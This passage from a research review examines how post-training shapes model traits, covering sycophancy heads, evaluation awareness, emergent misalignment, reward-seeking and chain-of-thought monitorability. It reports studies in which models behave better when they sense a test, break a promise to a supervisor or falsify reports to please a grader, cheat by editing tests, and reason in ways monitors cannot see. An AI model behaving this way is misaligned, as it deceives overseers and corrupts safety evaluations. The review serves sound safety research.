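The researchers then looked for the same heads in the base model. For this comparison, they replaced the remark with "The answer is (B)" in both models' prompts, because "I believe" presupposes a user and an assistant.

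| | Early opinion heads | Late answer-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads found in both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of assistant's effects against base model's | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the top ten, base → assistant | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.12 |

The base model already had both the heads that retrieve answers and the heads that carry the stated opinion. Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged but amplified the opinion heads, whose effect was typically about a third larger in the assistant. The average effect of the top ten opinion heads more than doubled, but this exaggerates the growth because the researchers picked those ten for being strongest in the assistant. The strongest late heads barely changed, though, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the growth.

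Following an answer stated in the context is a fault in an assistant, which is supposed to be right, but hardly one in a base model. If a document gives the answer as B, the rest of it will probably agree, and a good text predictor should predict that. Post-training seems to have inherited and strengthened a general tendency to use claims in the context.

This comparison covers one pair of models, and the assistant's chat template could still account for some of the amplification. Because it uses only questions on which both models gave in, it can't show how much more often the assistant gives in. It also doesn't cover all sycophancy. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads suppresses the original answer, and the researchers didn't look for those heads in the base model.

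### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make safety tests misleading. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separates three things called evaluation awareness: a change in behavior when a prompt looks like a test, a difference in activations between tests and real use, and a causal effect of that difference on the behavior. One can occur without the others, so each could have a different origin in training.

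Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared four checkpoints of Olmo 3 on how their activations differ between test and real-user prompts and on what they say about tests. To measure the difference in activations, they took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and averaged the differences across pairs. The resulting direction gives any new prompt a score for how test-like it is. They then checked whether the score separated real user requests from questions in MASK, a test of honesty.

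The base model already drew this distinction to some degree, and SFT clearly improved it. DPO and RLVR then changed little. The directions from the three post-trained checkpoints were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, so SFT reshaped the distinction as well as strengthening it.

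It is less clear what the direction represents. MASK questions differ from user requests in topic, style and length, and a score that picked up on those differences could be mistaken for a measure of awareness. The researchers respond that the direction was built from matched prompts, which reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out. Reporting the best layer also makes the result look stronger, since the score did worse than chance at several layers of the Olmo models.

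The second measure was how often a model's responses mentioned the possibility of a test. The table gives the share of responses to MASK questions that another language model, used as a judge, classified as showing at least a weak sign of this.

| Olmo 3 checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think (after RLVR) | 3.2% | 6.1% |

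Such remarks were rare at every stage but several times as common after SFT. Part of that increase could come from the format, because the base model answered directly while Think reasoned in writing first and had more room to comment. The internal score barely predicted which responses would contain such a remark, but adding the direction to the activations produced more of them, even in the base model. This effect grew from stage to stage at 7 billion parameters but was largest in the base model at 32 billion.

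In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) also had the base model write out its reasoning. They sampled responses to 444 harmful or adversarial prompts at many points in training. By the end of pretraining, the model followed the reasoning format 68% of the time, but only about 1.2% of its reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate of these mentions jumped early in SFT, dropped sharply after DPO and rose again by a factor of about 1.5 on average during RLVR.

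The jump during SFT apparently came from Olmo 3 imitating another model. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the SFT responses to the safety prompts that Bharadwaj and Kirk examined, and 21% of those responses raised the possibility of a test. Among these traits, this is the clearest case of post-training supplying a behavior that the base model almost never showed, although the base model may already have been able to tell tests from ordinary requests.

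The later stages are harder to explain. The preferred responses in the DPO data mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones (8% compared with 1.6%), which should have made the model mention tests more often, but it did so less often. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the low overall rate, but a commenter pointed out that DPO rewards the difference between the two responses, so the drop is still unexplained. There are no published responses for RLVR, but the increase during that stage can't come from imitating another model's text, because the model trains on its own answers.

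As with Olmo, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned more often that it was being tested as training progressed, according to an Anthropic report cited in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI.

### Broad misconduct after narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. OpenAI researchers looked for the internal cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's base model to compare the assistant's activations before and after such fine-tuning.

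Several latents that had become more active represented personas, or kinds of characters. The most influential was a "toxic persona" latent, which in ordinary text activates on the speech of morally dubious characters. Steering the original assistant towards this latent made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned models away from it improved their behavior. The narrow training had apparently made a character from pretraining more prominent, rather than teaching the model many new misdeeds. Ordinary post-training similarly promotes a character who refuses.

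Using a base-model dictionary supports this interpretation because its latents describe concepts that existed before any post-training. But the dictionary can't be used to find concepts that fine-tuning created. The steering results therefore show that an existing concept was enough to produce much of the misconduct, though new concepts may also have contributed. Kassem and colleagues' steering results on narrowly trained models support the same interpretation.

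### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to do what its developers intend, or only to do whatever its grader scores highly. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about the grader.

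The method has four steps:

1. Another language model writes thousands of realistic documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, about an imaginary world. In this world, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite style.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
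3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, with no mention of the preferences in the prompt.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy uses the style in question.

If R is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the gap is

logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). Suppose the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 40%. The gap is 1.39 − (−0.41) = 1.80, and a positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party likes, never how an AI behaves, so the model has nothing to imitate.

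The reversed preferences are essential to the design. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models treated the other parties as sharing it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please the users. Putting the instruction in the prompt would have created a different problem, because a capable model could recognize it as a test.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The measurement usually identified the party each version was trained to please. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think they trained that preference too weakly, and note that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

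They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, though the increase was clear on some sets and doubtful on others. The models' preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints just absorb documents better or act on them more.

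A second experiment was about honesty rather than coding style. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but can finish the work only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late checkpoint kept its promise when the documents described the grader as valuing honesty, and mostly broke it when only the leadership did. The 87% is close to its rate before any documents, so the documents substantially changed its behavior only when they linked honesty to reward. A task about falsifying regulatory reports gave a similar result.

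In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) had already studied how models reason about being graded or overseen. Højmark and colleagues note that such reasoning also became more common over the same run. Together, these two kinds of evidence make a good case that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in this model.

The study doesn't establish whether training created this sensitivity to the grader, because all four checkpoints come from within the reinforcement learning run and none is a base model. The early checkpoint already shows some sensitivity, which could come from the first part of the run, an earlier stage or pretraining text about how developers train AI. The study also covers only one run, mostly short programming tasks, and copies of the model that the researchers had altered by further fine-tuning. It doesn't describe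 the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

A before-and-after comparison strengthens the causal claim. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, further trained two models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice in short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned this way of cheating, so the models had learned something broader than a single trick. But both models had already been post-trained before the experiment.

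The obvious next step would be to run the same measurement on a base model, but the result could be hard to interpret. A base model might ignore the grader's preferences because it has no tendency to seek reward, or because nothing in the prompt leads it to write as a model being graded. The refusal experiments had the same problem, since Pythia's results depended on the prompt.

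## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability that the base model lacked?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models much better at solving problems on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems that the base model could not solve in any practical number of attempts. In open models of up to 32 billion parameters, the standard recipes mostly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Training can extend what the model can solve when it includes solutions from a stronger model, and perhaps when it lasts longer or covers unfamiliar tasks. The answer also depends on how many attempts the base model gets and on whether correct answers reached by luck count.

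### Giving each model many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers per problem would give a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the correct ones c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.44 here and is too low on average. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

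Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 90% of the problems in a test, and can never solve the rest. Its pass@k is 0.9 · (1 − 0.98^k). After RLVR, the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 60% |
| 16 | 25% | 60% |
| 64 | 65% | 60% |
| 256 | 89% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 55 attempts. Training therefore appears to add a lot of ability if we compare only first attempts, but to remove some if we compare only results at 256 attempts.

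The curves cross because training left the model unable to solve some problems that the base model can solve. If the trained model had solved the full 90% every time, the base model would have approached its score without passing it. Crossing curves are therefore evidence of loss, but they don't rule out gains, since a model could learn to solve ten new problems while losing the ability to solve thirty old ones. To find out whether training added any, researchers have to compare which problems each model solves.

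### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison at large scale. Their main tests compared the Qwen2.5 base models at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with their SimpleRL versions, which were trained by applying RLVR directly to the base model. They also tested two stronger recipes, Oat-Zero and DAPO. The models answered each problem 128 or 1,024 times on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. This probably put the base models at a disadvantage, so it can't explain how well they did.

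With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. When the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models solved more on all six benchmarks. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128. On AIME 2024, models trained with the stronger recipes scored up to nearly 30 points higher than their base models at k = 1, but the base models still scored higher when k was large enough.

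The lists of solved problems support the same interpretation. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 at least once, and its SimpleRL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a similar list of about 50 programming problems, the trained model missed four that its starting model had solved and solved only one new one. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model sample its correct solutions more efficiently but teaches it no fundamentally new ways to reason.

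They also followed a single training run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The table gives percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
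| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model kept getting better at solving its training problems on the first attempt, but the number of problems it could solve at all slowly fell. Part of this decline occurs because post-training makes the model's output less varied, though raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's reversed only a little of the decline.

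The evidence that RLVR failed to expand the range of problems the models could solve is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed that range. In a comparison of six RLVR algorithms at 256 attempts per problem, three scored slightly above the base model on the new Omni-MATH problems and three scored slightly below. All six scored slightly above it on MATH500, an easier set, but none beat it by more than 1.2 points on any set.

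The far right of each curve is also the least certain part. The researchers drew only as many answers per problem as the largest k, so at that k the estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Each AIME 2024 problem is worth 3.3 points, so one lucky answer can visibly move the curve. Only the mathematics tests started from base models; the programming and image tests started from models that had already been post-trained, so they show what RLVR adds to an assistant.

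Yue and colleagues also compare perplexity, the exponential of the average −ln p per token, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities under the base model as low as those of the base model's own most typical solutions. They take this to mean that the base model would probably have written such solutions itself.

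That doesn't follow, because an average over a long text can hide a few decisive tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on three tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 1% each. Together, those tokens make the solution a one-in-a-million event, but they raise its perplexity by only about 1.4%. The token-swapping experiments with these same models showed that a few dozen tokens can decide whether a solution succeeds.

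### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Every answer in AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one with probability 1 − 0.999^256, or about 23%. With 1,024 guesses, the probability is 64%.

Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems the models rarely got right to check whether the reasoning was sound. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

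These counts depend on what the checkers accept as sound. The researchers print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One of them asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the correct answer, 73. The final equation is valid, so this wasn't a random guess, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

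Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) build this stricter standard into the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their CoT-pass@k (CoT stands for chain of thought) uses the same estimator, but c counts only answers that are correct and follow from correct and complete reasoning. There were far too many solutions to check by hand, so they used another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one several times. They report results for three rules, which accept a solution if any, most or all of its judgments are favorable.

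The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version at up to 1,024 attempts. By ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on MATH500 and another competition set, where the base model soon found sound solutions too, and it made no difference on Minerva. The researchers suggest that DAPO's training problems, which were all math problems with whole-number answers, didn't prepare the model for Minerva's physics questions.

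They also explain why a reward for answers alone should improve the reasoning. In GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to each problem. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 20% of the responses contain sound reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, while only 10% of the flawed ones do. The average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Responses with sound reasoning then have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about 1.5, while flawed ones average about −0.4. Training on these advantages makes sound reasoning more common, even though nobody has checked the reasoning itself.

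The argument has two limits. First, training also reinforces flawed responses that happen to reach the right answer, because they get the same advantage as sound ones. In Wen and colleagues' own DAPO run, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained errors. Second, the theorem describes a shift of probability towards sound solutions that the model already writes sometimes, which is the kind of reweighting that Yue and colleagues describe. The remaining gap on AIME is the evidence that training does more than reweight.

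That gap was measured on one pair of models and scored by an automatic judge. The judge might grade a base model's untidy solutions more harshly than a trained model's orderly ones, although the researchers checked its grades on some of the hardest problems. The small hand-checked samples from the other study don't show a similar advantage for the trained model, but they come mostly from smaller models. It seems safe to say that ordinary pass@k overstates what base models can do on AIME, but the amount is uncertain.

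### Why problems the model never solves teach it nothing

The formula for the advantage also shows why RLVR has trouble teaching a model to solve problems beyond its current ability. If every response in a group fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Each advantage is then 0, so the reward from that problem doesn't change the weights. The same is true if every response succeeds.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group is useful. If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes G independent responses, the chance of at least one success and one failure is

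1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

With eight responses, the chance of a useful group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect responses, is 0.8% when the model's success rate is 0.1%, 34% when it is 5% and 99% when it is 50%. The model therefore learns least from the problems that are hardest for it. If a hint, an easier version or a worked solution to a similar problem raises the success rate from 0.1% to 5%, a useful group becomes about 40 times as likely.

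Their curriculum does this in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took, with a separate class for those it never solved.
2. A teacher model writes detailed solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the model trains on them with SFT.
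3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

They compared the result with ordinary RLVR on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 256 attempts.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
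| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

Across five models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The curriculum-trained models succeeded in 226 of the 538 cases where the starting model had failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. The published totals imply that they also failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

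Some of the 226 may be due to luck. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so sampling the same model again would also have produced some new successes. But luck should also produce differences in the opposite direction, and 226 is far more than 38.

The low scores in the last row are a bigger concern. Wen and colleagues trusted DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to judge competition solutions, yet here it solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt. Something in the test, perhaps a limit on answer length, seems to have made its score understate its ability. If so, part of the improvement could come from adapting to the test's conditions. At least three of the five starting models had also already been post-trained, so "base" in this study often refers to an assistant.

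The design also doesn't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues report results for the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, but not for the curriculum or the teacher's solutions alone. The teacher provided at most about 100 solutions per model, too few to account for most of the content, but they may have supplied methods that reinforcement learning then spread to other problems. The result shows that reinforcement learning with a little outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

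### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Longer training might extend a model's reach without a teacher. Wen and colleagues cite a study of prolonged RLVR, *ProRL*, that found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. *ProRL* suggests that earlier experiments covered only one subject and ended before the models could explore properly. Wen and colleagues also cite work on the model AceReason-Nemotron, whose pass@k was higher after training for values of k up to 1,024. Its lead was especially persistent on a set of recent programming problems. That is stronger evidence than a similar lead on AIME would be, because a lucky guess is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a set of tests.

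The cleanest test would be to train a model on a skill that its pretraining data can't have contained. Outsiders can't guarantee this for most released models because they don't know what was in the trillions of tokens of pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue therefore trained small models from scratch. They found that reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new setting only if pretraining had included a little of that setting. Cai and colleagues note that their curriculum follows the same principle by concentrating on problems at the edge of the model's competence.

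Reasoning models sometimes write their reasoning in strange, seemingly nonsensical language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that the pressure to maximize reward doesn't limit how far this drift can go, whereas SFT does. In its experiments, the drift arose specifically during RLVR on novel reasoning tasks, where the behavior that earns reward can't be elicited from the base model.

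A plausible reason is that on familiar tasks RLVR can reinforce solutions the model already writes in ordinary prose. A novel task has few such solutions, so training may settle on any text that leads to reward, readable or not. If this holds for other models, odd language would be a rough sign that reinforcement learning had gone beyond what the base model could already do, and those new abilities would be the hardest to inspect. The paper also proves that training can't limit the drift without limiting the reward.

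### Learning from a teacher

Distillation trains a model on the output of a stronger one, so it can teach the model things it would never have found itself. It often looks like part of the same process as RLVR because both produce reasoning models, but RLVR can only reinforce responses that the model has written itself. Distillation uses the SFT penalty, which is 13.8 for a step the model gives a one-in-a-million probability, so training raises that probability even though the model would almost never have tried the step.

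Yue and colleagues found this difference in pass@k curves when they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RLVR and another that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, its much larger reasoning model. Only the distilled model stayed clearly above the base model across the whole range of k. This fits the explanation, though it is one model on one kind of task.

*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) shows how much a small model can learn from a teacher without seeing its reasoning. The tasks require many actions in a row, such as those in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs across several apps. The makers of the strongest closed models hide the models' chains of thought, so the researchers trained the student only on the teacher's actions and left the reasoning section empty.

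| Training for Qwen3-4B | AppWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 18% |
| The same, with short summaries of the teacher's reasoning | 35% |
| Visible output and reasoning summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% |

With the last of these, the student also went from fixing 3% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified to 28%. When the researchers switched its reasoning back on, it reasoned in its own style but acted like the teacher. These are single-attempt gains in a model that had already been post-trained, so they don't show how many of the tasks it could have completed with many attempts. But if a model completes 7% of long tasks by itself, RLVR would have little to reinforce on most of the others.

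Many released reasoning models have been through both distillation and reinforcement learning, so comparing one with its base model may not show which of the two added an ability. If Olmo 3 Think solves a problem that its base model never does, the ability may have come from the other models' solutions in its SFT data. Distillation also doesn't explain how the ability first arose, since the teacher must have gained it from its own pretraining, from reinforcement learning or from another teacher.

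### When is an ability "in" the base model?

Sometimes a base model's reasoning ability is very easy to elicit. Yang Jingli (2026), reporting for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, describes *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, a study by researchers at MIT and other institutions. The researchers noticed that about half of the Olmo 3 7B base model's correct answers to MATH500 problems began with a full stop and two line breaks, compared with 14% of its wrong answers. They then searched for short openings that the base model was fairly likely to write and that led to consistent answers across repeated samples.

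For Olmo 3, the search chose a full stop and line breaks followed by "Okay". Starting every answer this way raised the base model's accuracy from 42% to 78%, without changing any weights or adding worked examples. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored slightly lower, at 75%. On this benchmark, reinforcement learning apparently helped mostly by making the model start its answers in the right way. The cue may come from midtraining, as the paper's title suggests, since Olmo 3's midtraining included reasoning traces by other models. A base model without such data might not respond to an opening like this.

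At the other extreme, a base model may write a correct solution once in a million attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of finding it is 0.1%. A 50% chance would take about 693,000 attempts, or about 1.4 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens per attempt. The search would also need an automatic check to recognize the solution. Yue and colleagues point out that their base models needed at most 1,024 attempts, which anyone with a few GPUs can run.

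Whether a base model counts as having an ability depends on how many attempts, how much searching for prompts and what kind of checker one allows. For an auditor who wants to know whether someone could misuse the model, the relevant limit is how much sampling, searching and checking that person could do. A user with a question nobody has answered usually has no way to check the answers, so only the first few attempts matter. By the user's standard, a model that goes from one success in a million attempts to nine in ten has gained an ability, even if training only made answers it could already produce more likely.

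### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

All these measurements concern models that reason in writing. Models can also solve some problems without written steps, and this ability seems to have a different origin. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reasoned better without written steps when their base models had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better. Some changes of architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could instead increase a model's control over what its written reasoning looks like.

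Both trends make models harder to monitor, because a model can leave out written steps it doesn't need, or make them misleading if it can control them. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning. A correlation leaves room for other causes, since base models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger. But it fits the view that post-training mostly inherits this ability.

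Reinforcement learning can still improve the reasoning a model does without writing it out, on particular tasks. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train small instruction-tuned models on 40 kinds of puzzle. To test whether the answers depended on the written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at each token and asked for the answer immediately. If the model gives its final answer the same probability after a few words as after the full text, the rest of the text makes little difference to the answer.

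RLVR raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but on 19 of the 40 tasks, the model's answers depended less on its written reasoning after training than before. On 18 tasks, the reasoning ended up having almost no effect on the answers. Where the reasoning mattered little and was too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The reasoning became reliably more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The model had apparently learned many of the tasks without needing to reason in words.

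This complicates the stricter version of pass@k. A sound written solution shows that the model can produce one, but not that the model used it to reach its answer. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, though, a little SFT on good solutions before RLVR made answers depend more on the written reasoning, as did an extra reward for reasoning that the answer depended on.

### Models that nobody outside can test

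The strongest reasoning systems of 2026 have no public base version, so outsiders can't plot their pass@k curves. The developers may have used far more reinforcement learning, on more varied tasks, than the open models in these studies received. Some of that training involves long tasks with feedback from software tools. Yue and colleagues name this kind of repeated interaction as a likely way past the limits they found, so their results don't establish a limit for current systems.

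Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides indirect evidence from open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base versions have the same perplexity, capability on an index that combines many benchmarks has grown 52% as fast as it has at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something the base model's perplexity doesn't capture, and post-training is the main candidate.

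The index can't separate new abilities from more reliable use of old ones. Base models with equal perplexity may also differ in ability, since midtraining on reasoning traces could improve one without much changing its perplexity on ordinary text. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models. The estimate does show that the practical gains from everything outside base-model prediction are large, whichever explanation is right.
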